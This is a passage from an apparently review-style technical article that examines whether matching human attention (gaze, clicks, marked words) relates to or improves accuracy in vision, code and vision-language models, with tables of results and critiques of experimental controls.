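$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

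Intersection over Union (IoU) is 1 when the area most important to the model coincides with the evidence region, and 0 when the two don't overlap. The Pointing Game measures only whether the single most important point lies inside the evidence region. A network that recognises a dog by its nose would score badly on IoU and well on the Pointing Game.

In one experiment, Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. The evidence region was the digit. One network learned from pictures in which the square's colour revealed the digit, and another from pictures in which the colour was random. In a second experiment, networks judged whether a person was smiling, and the evidence region was the mouth. One of these networks learned from photographs in which black-haired people were usually smiling and blond people usually weren't.

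| Network | Accuracy, shortcut present | Accuracy, shortcut removed | Most important point in the evidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained without the shortcut | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, trained with the shortcut | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, trained without the shortcut | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, trained with the shortcut | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0.0% |

In both pairs, the less aligned network is slightly more accurate on the test that contains the shortcut but far less accurate once the shortcut is gone. So for the same two networks, alignment and accuracy can be negatively related on one test and positively related on another. The shortcuts here are much stronger than most natural ones, and two pairs of networks are too few to tell how often this happens.

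Low alignment doesn't always indicate a shortcut. The smile network trained without a shortcut was more than 90% accurate, although its most important point was usually outside the mouth. Cheeks and eyes also show whether someone is smiling. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile classifier on balanced data. All three were 92–93% accurate, but their most important point fell on the mouth in 84%, 0.2% and 39% of pictures. The second copy relied mostly on the nose. If retraining can change alignment this much, a model-level test that includes only one version of each network is very noisy.

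The team also scored 195 ImageNet networks, using boxes around the labelled objects. Some networks had high accuracy but low alignment, and others had the reverse. The two scores ranked the networks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but average IoU depended heavily on the attribution method. It ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a convolutional layer.

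Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues caution against comparing the two, because transformers cut the image into patches and their gradient maps often highlight rectangles. The same problem affects the trade-off that Fel and colleagues found, since they used plain gradients for every network. But it can't fully explain the trade-off, because ConvNeXt is convolutional.

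Bang and colleagues tested whether the better-aligned networks also cope better with new tasks, as they should if human-like attention made networks more reliable in general. They had the ImageNet networks classify CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, after a single example of each class. Performance was not correlated with alignment. CIFAR-100 pictures usually contain one object and little else, so they may have few backgrounds that could mislead a network.

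### Changing one thing at a time

A comparison of existing networks can't show whether accuracy and human-like attention are incompatible. Fel and colleagues therefore trained four networks for both, with a method they call the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty for differences between the model's map $g$ and the human map $h$:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \right\rVert^2 + \text{classification loss} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

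$P_i$ shrinks a map to scale $i$, so the penalty compares fine detail and broad layout. The function $z$ rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the above-average parts, so the penalty does not depend on how a network ranks the unimportant regions. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters $\theta_j$, and the two $\lambda$ values weight the two penalties.

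Harmonizing a vision transformer raised its alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar gains. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment is therefore not inevitable.

The evidence that the human maps caused the gain in accuracy is weaker. The team checked that their training recipe without the maps reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet50, but they mention no such check for the transformer, so a better recipe could account for some of its improvement. The main comparison also lacks a control with the human maps shuffled across pictures, which would show whether the networks benefited from information about where people look in each picture or just from a penalty that favours smooth, central maps.

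The high alignment scores are partly a result of the training, because the training penalty and the test use the same kind of gradient map. A separate experiment is more convincing. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the share of visible pixels much as people's did, although it had not been trained to do this. Among ordinary networks, BagNet33 matched people most closely, even though it was one of the less accurate ones.

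Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated a different factor, the training goal. They trained 11 versions of one architecture with different mixtures of two goals, naming the object in an image and learning which images are likely to occur. Alignment with ClickMe was highest for a mixture, as were the results on five other measures of human-like vision.

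With 11 settings, a peak placed at random would miss both ends 82% of the time, so a peak between the ends on one benchmark is weak evidence. Finding this on all six benchmarks is stronger evidence, though it would still happen about 30% of the time if the peaks were random and independent. Many of the peaks were near an even mixture, which makes the result more credible. The result suggests that training purely for classification doesn't produce the most human-like maps, even when architecture and data stay fixed.

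### Code models

Of the six code models Kou and colleagues studied, GPT-4 was the most accurate but had by far the lowest alignment with programmers' attention. It solved 67% of the programming tasks, while CodeParrot solved 3.6%. The table shows the agreement between each model's five highest-scoring tokens and the words programmers marked, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

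| Model | Tasks solved | BERT masking | SHAP | Last-layer attention, while reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 0.04 | 0.12 | not available |
| CodeGen | 23.7% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| InCoder | 15.2% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| GPT-J | 11.6% | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| PolyCoder | 5.6% | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| CodeParrot | 3.6% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

GPT-4's low alignment appears only with BERT masking. With SHAP, GPT-4 ties with PolyCoder for the highest score at five tokens and ranks first at ten, with 0.20 against 0.17 to 0.19 for the others. These differences are tiny, so SHAP shows no relation between accuracy and alignment. With BERT masking, GPT-4's disadvantage nearly disappears at 20 tokens (0.11 against 0.12 or 0.13), but 20 tokens cover most of the words in a typical description.

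Using F1 scores, which have fewer ties, the rank correlation between alignment and accuracy is −0.37 with BERT masking and +0.26 with SHAP. Neither is significant, because with six models a correlation would need to be at least 0.89 in either direction. Without GPT-4, the BERT masking correlation is +0.10.

Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may reason about a task differently from programmers, but there are more mundane explanations. When BERT masking replaces an important word, a strong model might work out the intended task from the remaining words and write much the same program, which would give the replaced word a low score. GPT-4 might also word its program differently from one run to the next, which would add noise to every score. Neither would mean that the model had failed to use the words programmers care about.

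The last column shows that alignment with human attention is a poor indicator of ability. CodeParrot, the weakest model, matches programmers' attention far more closely than any other open model does. Its last-layer attention falls on many of the words programmers focus on, but it still can't write the program.

### Captioning models and VLMs

Christian and colleagues compared four captioning models with the same training data and sequence of training stages, which avoids some of these confounds. Each model combines a CNN or vision transformer (ViT) encoder with an LSTM or Transformer decoder. The table gives alignment as a percentage of the human ceiling for two tasks: saying what someone in the picture is paying attention to, and describing the scene.

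| Map | Someone's attention | Same, centre bias removed | Scene description | Same, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| CNN + Transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| ViT + Transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Fixed central blob | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
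| Outlines of the people | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

The LSTM decoders scored higher than the Transformer decoders with the same encoder in every comparison. Blurring all the maps, in case smoother maps had favored the LSTM models, raised every score but didn't change the order. Decoder type might not be the cause, though, because the Transformer decoders have four layers and the LSTM decoders have one. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that decoder type is confounded with size.

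These results show that design affects alignment, but not that better-aligned models write better captions. The team used BLEU-4, a caption-quality score, to decide which stage of training to keep, but the gaze analysis doesn't relate alignment to that score. The raw results for the two general VLMs suggest that alignment is a poor guide to ability. Both can do far more than write captions, but in alignment Molmo only roughly equals the much smaller CNN + LSTM model, and Qwen falls below it.

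With centre bias removed, Molmo has the highest alignment of any model on both tasks, while Qwen still scores at or below most of the small models. Qwen's attention maps are coarse, with 8 × 8 cells against Molmo's 28 × 28, so resolution may explain some of the gap between them. Simply outlining the people in a picture also scores high, so when the task is about people, a map can look very human without containing any information about what they are doing.

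Which model is most human-like also depends on the human data. Christian and colleagues used the same attention maps to predict brain activity in people viewing photographs. The decoder had made the larger difference for gaze, but it had no overall effect for brain activity, where the encoder mattered.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* covers two newer VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 26B, and asks whether their maps change with the task as people's do. The study used 4,887 photographs. One group of people searched each for an object, and another group viewed it in order to remember it. The models received similar instructions and named the points they would examine. The study also made maps from attention weights. These are the correlations with people doing the same task, for photographs that contained the object:

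| Task and source of the map | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, named points | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Search, attention weights | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Memory, named points | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Memory, attention weights | 0.41 | 0.13 |

As mentioned earlier, Gemma's search maps matched people's more closely when the people were doing the same task. This held for both models, both tasks and each kind of map the study used, so these VLMs' maps vary with the task rather than always marking the same generally interesting places. On the search task, which model is more human-like depends on the kind of map. Qwen is slightly more human-like in the points it names, and Gemma is more human-like in its attention weights.

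The study doesn't compare alignment with accuracy, and two models would be too few to establish a relation. But it shows why some tasks would produce a positive relation almost automatically. People searching for a stop sign look at the stop sign, so a model that points to it correctly will also match their gaze. When the object was absent, the correlations for named points fell to 0.45 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. A match then requires knowing where people would expect the object to be, which is a better test of human-like attention but doesn't test the ability to find objects.

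### Whether the relation has reversed

For ImageNet classifiers, the relation between accuracy and alignment with human attention has probably reversed. Alignment rose with accuracy among weaker networks and fell among stronger ones, at least along the frontier. The evidence for a change is fairly good, but it comes largely from one research group and from gradient maps. The pattern is less consistent with the boxes and Grad-CAM maps that Bang and colleagues used.

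The period, the type of network and the training data changed together, so it is harder to say which of them is the cause. Linsley and colleagues found that training data and training methods predicted alignment among networks less accurate than the turning point, but not among more accurate ones. This counts against a simple explanation in which transformers or larger datasets are the cause.

There is no comparable evidence for language models or VLMs. A useful test would follow one VLM through training, or compare several sizes from one model family, using the same pictures and human attention maps throughout. It would need to correct for centre bias and measure accuracy on pictures with and without the usual shortcuts. If alignment predicted accuracy only on pictures without the shortcuts, it would be useful for finding models likely to fail outside a benchmark, even though it would rank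 them poorly on the benchmark itself.

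## Experiments that change where a model looks

To test whether a model errs because it looks in the wrong place, researchers change its attention and measure whether its answers improve. Comparing existing models can't establish this. Most researchers train the model's attention to match human attention maps. A few keep the model unchanged and alter its input or output while it answers.

### Adding human attention to the training loss

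A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as its outputs get further from the correct ones. To train on human attention, researchers usually add a second term, which grows as the model's attention map gets further from the human one:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(h, m)$$

As before, $h$ and $m$ are the human and model shares of attention. $D$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to reducing that distance. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. If $\lambda$ is very large, the network may match human attention more closely but get fewer answers right. The network needs the human maps only during training.

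$D$ is often the KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two maps. *Gaze-VLM* uses $\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, h)$, while Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use $\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, m)$. Suppose people split their gaze equally between a cup and a hand, and the model gives the cup 99% of its attention and the hand 1%. The penalty is 0.92 bits with *Gaze-VLM*'s order and 2.33 bits with Pani and Yang's. *Gaze-VLM*'s order mainly penalizes attention to places people ignored, while Pani and Yang's mainly penalizes giving too little attention to places where people looked.

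If accuracy then rises from 60% to 65%, the human maps are only one possible reason. The model may also have trained for longer or gained extra layers. The added term makes it harder to fit the training examples closely, which can improve answers to new questions whatever the term contains (regularisation). Human maps also tend to be smooth and central, and a model might benefit from those properties without learning where people looked in a particular picture.

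A shuffled control tests for all of this at once. Researchers repeat the training but pair each picture with the human map of a different picture. If accuracy still rises to 65%, the gain didn't come from knowing where people looked in each picture. Random maps are a similar control, but they also remove the smoothness and the centre bias. Leaving out the added term is a much weaker control, because it can't distinguish the effect of human maps from that of any other penalty.

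### Human cues and random cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed how much this can matter. They used VQA-CPv2, a rearranged question-answering benchmark in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A model that has learned to guess from the question alone does badly on the test set. UpDown, for example, answered 84.0% of the training questions and 40.1% of the test questions correctly.

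Two methods had raised the test score by 8 to 10 points, apparently by teaching models to use the right part of the picture. Both use the model's sensitivity, how strongly the probability of an answer responds to changes in a region of the picture. HINT ranks the regions by human attention and penalises the model when its sensitivities rank them differently. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong one even more. In these experiments, the importance of each region came from human attention maps for HINT and from people's written explanations for SCR.

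Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with deliberately bad cues. They made irrelevant cues by inverting the human scores, which pushed the model towards the regions people had ignored. They made random cues by giving every region an arbitrary importance, either fixed or redrawn on each pass through the data.

| Cues | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
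| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain is 8 to 9 points whatever the cues, and the differences between kinds of cue were not significant.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. The penalty makes it harder for the model to memorise which answers are common in the training set, which helps on this benchmark because different answers are common in the test set. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. On the original benchmark, VQAv2, where the same answers are common in both sets, the same methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to between 59% and 62%.

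They then tested this explanation directly, with a penalty that contains no information about pictures at all. If $P$ holds the model's scores for every possible answer and $A$ the correct scores, the loss is

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(P, 0)$$

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard measure of how far the scores are from their targets. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the score of the right answer. Training with this crude penalty gave 48.2–48.9% on the test set, about as good as training with the human cues.

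Training on human cues did make more of the model's correct answers depend mainly on a relevant region, though still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. It may also have changed which questions HINT got right, though the number of right answers stayed the same. The versions trained on irrelevant and random cues agreed with one another (both right or both wrong) on 94–97% of the test questions, but the version trained on human cues agreed with them on only 90–92%.

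Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such experiments never tested good cues fairly. Models like UpDown receive only features of the objects that a detector has found in the picture. If the detector misses a cow, or labels it a horse, directing the model to that spot teaches it nothing useful. In their data from the GQA benchmark, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. The usual way of choosing cues made this worse by counting any detected object in roughly the right place as relevant. This gave 5.4 relevant objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the object's identity also had to match.

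They corrected both problems. In training, they added missing objects and repaired misidentified ones. For testing, they selected the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table gives each training method's gain, in percentage points, over the same model without it, on test questions whose common answers differ from those in training.

| Method | Usual training, all questions | Corrected training, questions with complete information |
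|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | +3.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +1.6 |

AttAlign is closest to the loss described above because it penalises attention weights that differ from the relevance scores. VisFIS combines several penalties with altered training examples, so some of its gain may have causes besides better alignment.

This only partly answers Shrestha and colleagues. HINT and SCR, the methods they tested, still gain less than 2 points, and Reich and Schultz's accuracy comparison includes no version trained on random cues. But the quality of the cues does seem to matter, which it shouldn't if any penalty worked equally well. With the same corrected training data but cues chosen by location alone, AttAlign gained 1.5 points instead of 3.6, and VisFIS gained 3.9 instead of 6.3.

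The two studies can both be right because they used different data and tests. Reich and Schultz took their main cues from GQA's record of which objects each question refers to, not from human gaze. Their result supports teaching models to use the evidence, which isn't quite the same as teaching them to look where people look.

### Reasoning guided by gaze

The 2026 study by Sarch and colleagues has more complete controls than most. Over 7,109 trials, they recorded the eye movements of 58 people as they answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. Participants could zoom in around the point they were looking at and leave markers to keep track of what they had counted. The team used 6,411 trials for training and held back the rest.

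The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate worked solutions written by a much larger model, rather than using the added loss described above. Each step in these solutions names a location in the picture. The larger model was given the picture and the question, usually with a person's fixations, but not the correct answer. The team sampled 25 solutions per trial and threw out those that were wrong, repetitive or self-contradictory.

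The study compared several ways of using the fixations. In the strictest, the solution needed a step for every fixation. In another, the solution could leave out fixations but not add other places. In the most flexible, the larger model could ignore the fixations or name other places. One version used no gaze data, and another used the raw fixations with a transcript of what the person had said aloud. The shuffled control repeated the strictest version with fixations from other trials.

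Alignment is again measured in bits per fixation, here relative to a uniform map. One half of the human data predicted the other half with a score of 1.97 bits per fixation.

| Worked solutions used in training | Accuracy | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Alignment after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 0.46 | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
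| Gaze as a hint | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Some fixations, no other places | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | not run | not run |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Before reinforcement learning, training on every fixation gave the highest alignment, but shuffling the fixations made almost no difference to accuracy. On the visual search questions, where knowing where to look should help most, the model scored slightly higher with shuffled fixations (47.0% against 45.3%). Training on the raw recordings also gave high alignment but left the model less accurate than it was before training.

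Fixations probably make poor reasoning steps because they include glances at the wrong objects and second looks at things a person has forgotten. A model can keep the whole picture available, so it has less need to look back. The model trained on every fixation re-examined the same places far more often, and Sarch and colleagues report that this often led to confusion and loops.

Using gaze as a hint worked much better, but most of the improvement didn't come from gaze. Worked solutions without gaze raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and the hints added another 1.1. Nearly all of the gain from hints came from visual search, where they raised accuracy by 3.0 points, while on charts they lowered it by half a point. This pattern is consistent with human gaze mainly helping a model find things. The evidence is weak, though, because the team didn't test shuffled hints, and any list of locations might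 have prompted the larger model to write solutions that explore more of the picture. The reported margins of error also cover only repeated tests of a trained model, not repeated training, so chance variation in training could account for a difference of about one point.

The team then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data and rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, correct formatting. Accuracy rose for every version trained this way, and the hints no longer gave an advantage over using no gaze, with both at 68.8%. Alignment also rose in most versions, including the one that had never used gaze. Learning to answer correctly can therefore make a model's chosen locations more like those of humans, so a link between alignment and accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that alignment improves accuracy.

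Part of that rise came from the model naming more points. In the version trained with hints, the share of human fixations that fell near a named point rose from 42% to 60%, while the share of named points near a fixation stayed at about 84%.

The hints still improved the model's pointing after reinforcement learning. Of the points named by the hint-trained model, 84.1% were on or near the thing the step described, compared with 79.8% for the model trained without gaze. Another AI model made these judgements, and human raters agreed with it 87–90% of the time. This would help someone check an answer, although the answers were no more accurate.

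All these scores concern the points a model writes down, so the study doesn't test what happens when the model's internal attention moves.

### More human attention, same accuracy

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, did change internal attention, and used a shuffled control. The model was a vision transformer that names the object in a photograph. The human maps came from SALICON, whose mouse data Sood and colleagues had compared with eye tracking. Knights trained only the weights of the attention layers, about a third of the model, with the loss

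$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the human map and the model's attention rollout map. $L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises any change in the final vector from which the model picks its answer.

Training on the correct maps improved alignment on all five scores, compared with both the original model and the shuffled control. People give small objects more attention relative to their area than large ones. The original model did the reverse, the shuffled control showed no preference, and the trained model slightly preferred small objects. The trained model also concentrated its attention a little more than the original did, but this closed only about a tenth of the gap between the original model and people.

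Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, distorted ones and objects seen from unusual angles. Knights found Bayes factors of at least 89 to 1 in favour of "no difference" on each test, meaning the data fit that hypothesis at least 89 times better than the hypothesis that accuracy changed.

So a model's attention can become more human without making the model less accurate. But the study is a poor test of whether human-like attention removes errors, because the distillation term trained the model to keep its old final vector. A model that keeps that vector will also keep its old answers, including the wrong ones. A better test would drop that term and train the model on correct labels, with real maps in one version and shuffled maps in another.

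The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The model's correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that convolutional networks have no separate attention weights to adjust, so changing where they look damages what they have learned. That can't be a general rule, because the neural harmonizer improved both alignment and accuracy in a ResNet-50. The training procedure seems a more likely cause, especially since it made the model's maps less similar to human ones.

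### First-person video

The largest reported gains come from video and robotics. *Gaze-VLM* uses recordings from head-mounted cameras with eye trackers. The models watch a few seconds of video and describe what the wearer is doing or about to do. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how close the description is in meaning to a reference written by GPT-4V. Training on gaze raised the scores of five models by 0.09 to 0.11 for predictions and by 0.05 to 0.07 for current activities. The models' attention also overlapped more with human gaze.

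The study has several controls, though not a shuffled one. These are the prediction scores for one of the models, OpenFlamingo:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 |
| Extra attention layers, no gaze | 0.67 |
| Gaze method with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.63 |
| Gaze drawn onto the pictures | 0.69 |
| Gaze coordinates given as text | 0.70 |
| Trained on single gaze points | 0.65 |
| Trained on gaze collected over 200 milliseconds | 0.75 |

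The extra layers explain little of the gain, and the added loss clearly contributes to it. But none of these versions pairs a video with someone else's gaze, so the gain could still come from concentrating attention in general.

The result for single gaze points is also puzzling. *Gaze-VLM* attributes it to noise, because a single point may fall in the middle of an eye movement, and to forcing attention into too small an area. But people move their eyes only about three times a second, so points collected over 200 milliseconds should mostly come from one or two fixations. The two kinds of map should therefore be similar, and it's hard to see why their results differ by 0.10 and why single points, which are also real human gaze, give no gain.

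If the human content does matter in this task, it would be because the gaze belongs to the person whose next action the model has to predict. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so the maps contain information about the answer. Consistent with this, the method gained only about 0.01 on single still images. An onlooker's gaze at a photograph contains much less information about the answer to a question, so these gains may not carry over to ordinary question answering.

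An evaluator who didn't know which model had written each description also checked for invented details, and found them in 41 of 200 descriptions from the original model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained one. The difference is encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance if the two sets are treated as independent samples ($p \approx 0.08$).

### Robots

Pani and Yang, who also wrote *Gaze-VLM*, applied the idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used a network that predicts human gaze from video, because robot datasets rarely include eye tracking. The predicted regions overlapped well with the regions people looked at most in real eye-tracking data.

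On a set of simulated tasks that involve finding a bowl in different places, training on predicted gaze raised the success rate from 85.9% to 95.5%. Alignment also rose, with the model's ten most-attended patches containing 51% of the predicted gaze after training, up from 19%. Average success over four sets of tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, and a second model, OpenVLA, gained 5.7 points. Pani and Yang also report gains of 8 to 12 points on a physical robot at the end of training, but elsewhere in the paper they write that they haven't yet evaluated the method on one.

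They tried other target maps on the bowl tasks:

| Target for the model's attention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.9% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 95.5% |
| The same, with the predictor tuned on real eye tracking | 94.8% |
| Gaze predicted from single frames (DeepGaze) | 86.3% |
| Attention spread evenly over the picture | 57.1% |

This is good evidence that the content of the map matters and that training attention badly can cause failures. It doesn't show that the map's similarity to human attention matters. The even map is a harsh comparison because it discourages any concentration of attention, useful or not. A shuffled map would have been a fairer comparison because it is as concentrated as a real one. DeepGaze also predicts human fixations but gave almost no benefit, so attending roughly where humans look was not enough.

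Unlike DeepGaze, the network that makes the successful maps uses a run of frames that includes some after the current moment, so its maps can reveal which object the robot is about to handle. A map that only marked that object might work equally well. Pani and Yang could test this by training on such a map, without human gaze.

The gain was also very uneven across the ten tasks. More than half of it came from one task, picking up the bowl next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. The gaze-trained model did worse on two tasks.

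Finally, success depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Average success over the four sets was 90.8% with $\lambda = 0.001$, 82.2% with 0.01, which is no better than training without gaze, and 41.6% with 10. A stronger push towards human attention therefore doesn't always help. Pani and Yang conclude that gaze works best as a loose guide, much as Sarch and colleagues found with their hints.

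### Changing the picture as a model answers

Some methods leave the trained model unchanged. Liu and colleagues, for example, used the model's own attention to edit the image. They also found that VLMs often attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly.

Liu and colleagues start from the best-matching layers described earlier, which they can identify with about 100 labelled examples. For a new question, they average the attention in those layers, remove isolated spikes (patches with more than ten times the attention of every neighbour), and smooth the rest into a soft mask. They lay the mask over the picture to highlight the parts the model attended to, and the model answers from the edited version. The method needs no further training, and they report consistent accuracy improvements for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

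The improvement doesn't show that human-like attention produces right answers, because the mask comes from the model's attention, not a person's. The mask can only help if that attention was already mostly in the right place, since otherwise it would hide the evidence. It changes the input by removing some distracting detail from the picture. The method therefore seems to correct a failure to use the evidence, whereas the claim about mismatch concerns a failure to attend to it. That explanation still needs a control, such as a mask of the same size and shape taken from another picture.

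An older result supports the causal claim more directly. UpDown gained 8 points when Chen and colleagues gave it the correct evidence regions, which shows that misplaced attention caused some of its errors. But nobody can replace attention this simply in a model with a thousand attention heads.

### Strengthening part of a prompt

Tian and Zhang (2025) developed a similar method for text in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. They found that language models give the user's request a shrinking share of their attention as they write more code, and that programs that failed were longer than programs that passed. On medium-difficulty tasks, for example, failed programs averaged 664 tokens and passing programs averaged 475. Tian and Zhang infer that models make mistakes because they drift away from the request.

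Neither finding establishes that. Attention weights sum to 1, so the request's share will shrink as more tokens are added. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token request would get half of it after 100 tokens of code and a tenth after 900. Failed programs may be longer because their tasks were harder, even within one difficulty level, or because longer programs have more places for a bug.

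Their method runs the model twice for each new token, once with the full prompt and once with a chosen part of it masked. The difference between the two sets of scores shows what the chosen part contributes, and the method enlarges that contribution:

$$\text{new score} = \omega \times \text{score}_{\text{full}} + (1-\omega) \times \text{score}_{\text{masked}}$$

When $\omega = 1$, the scores don't change. In an invented example, a model asked to count uppercase vowels is choosing between "AEIOU" and "aeiou". With the full prompt, they score 2.0 and 2.2, so the model would choose "aeiou". With "uppercase" masked, they score 1.0 and 2.4. At $\omega = 1.5$, the new scores are $1.5 \times 2.0 - 0.5 \times 1.0 = 2.5$ and $1.5 \times 2.2 - 0.5 \times 2.4 = 2.1$, so the model chooses "AEIOU".

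The largest gain was on HumanEval, where DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B went from solving 75.6% of the tasks to 88.5%. The gain averaged 5.5 points across HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both, but only 1.6 and 1.9 points on two harder benchmarks.

These comparisons favour the method because it is used only after the model's ordinary program has failed a supplied test. It therefore can't spoil a program that was already right, and it gives the model a second attempt that the baseline doesn't get. Simply asking the model to try again might have solved some of the same tasks. Tian and Zhang also report better results than methods that let a model revise its code after seeing the test's error messages, which is a fairer comparison.

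Although described as steering attention, the method changes the scores from which the model picks its next token and leaves the attention weights unedited. A program may improve because the model now follows the word "uppercase" more closely, but this could happen even if the model had already attended to that word and given it too little influence on the output. To test whether the gain is related to human attention, researchers could strengthen the influence of the words that programmers marked as important in one version and of an equal number of other words in another. They could then check whether strengthening the marked words helps most on the tasks where the model's attention had differed most from the programmers'.

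## Errors examined one at a time, and people shown the maps

Averages over many items can show that errors are more common when model and human attention differ, but not how a particular error came about. To learn that, researchers have to find the mistake in a wrong answer and check whether the attention map points to its cause. If maps do point to causes, people who see them should be able to catch errors, and several experiments have tested whether they can.

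### 211 wrong programs

Kou and colleagues examined individual errors by CodeGen and GPT-4, the two most accurate models in their study. These models wrote 920 wrong programs for the tasks in which programmers had marked the important words. The team randomly sampled 211 of these programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. Two researchers worked out what was wrong with each program, which took 10 to 15 minutes for the harder tasks, and then checked whether they could explain the mistake using the BERT masking map. After the first 50 programs, they agreed on a list of attention patterns and labelled the rest independently.

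They judged that attention patterns explained 57 of the errors (27%). Of these, 54 were programs from CodeGen (31% of its errors) and 3 were from GPT-4 (8%).

One task asks for a function that matches a string with an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program accepts a string only if it contains "ab", so it wrongly rejects a plain "a". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" was among the highest-scoring words on the map. Kou and colleagues concluded that the model ignored the condition because it didn't attend to those words.

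That is plausible, but the map adds little evidence for it. As in the text-to-SQL study, the low score nearly follows from the error, because replacing the words of a condition that the program ignores usually changes nothing.

The headline figure also combines two very different kinds of error:

| Pattern on the attention map | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Low scores on a condition | 6 |
| Low scores on a descriptive word, such as "largest" | 13 |
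| Low scores on an operation, such as "count" | 6 |
| Low scores on a data type | 7 |
| High score on the right word, but the wrong code for it | 25 |
| No pattern that explains the error | 154 |

The 25 programs in the fifth row count against the claim that mismatch predicts errors. One task asks for the nth Bell number, which is the number of ways to divide n things into groups. The word "bell" was among the highest-scoring words, but CodeGen's program computes a factorial. For five things, it returns 120 instead of 52. The model attended to the word that matters but apparently hadn't learned what it meant. Without these 25 programs, missing attention explains 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%.

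Some of the 32 are doubtful too. One task asks for words that contain a "z" somewhere other than the start or end. CodeGen's program removes the first letter from one copy of the word and the last letter from another, then checks whether the two are equal, which happens only if every letter in the word is the same. Kou and colleagues attribute this to missing attention to a data type, because "z" had a low score. But "z" isn't a data type, and the program is so far from the task that low attention to one letter probably doesn't explain everything wrong with it.

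The biggest gap in the analysis is that nobody examined correct programs for the same patterns. Neglected words are common on these maps whether or not the program works. Across all the tasks, CodeGen's ten highest-scoring tokens include 69% of the words the programmers marked, so roughly two of the seven marked words in a typical description fall outside the top ten. Someone who starts from a wrong program and looks for a neglected word will often find one. If people searching the same way found a suspicious word in 15% of the correct programs, the pattern would have no connection with errors. A fairer test would mix right and wrong programs and ask raters to find neglected conditions and operations without telling them which programs had failed.

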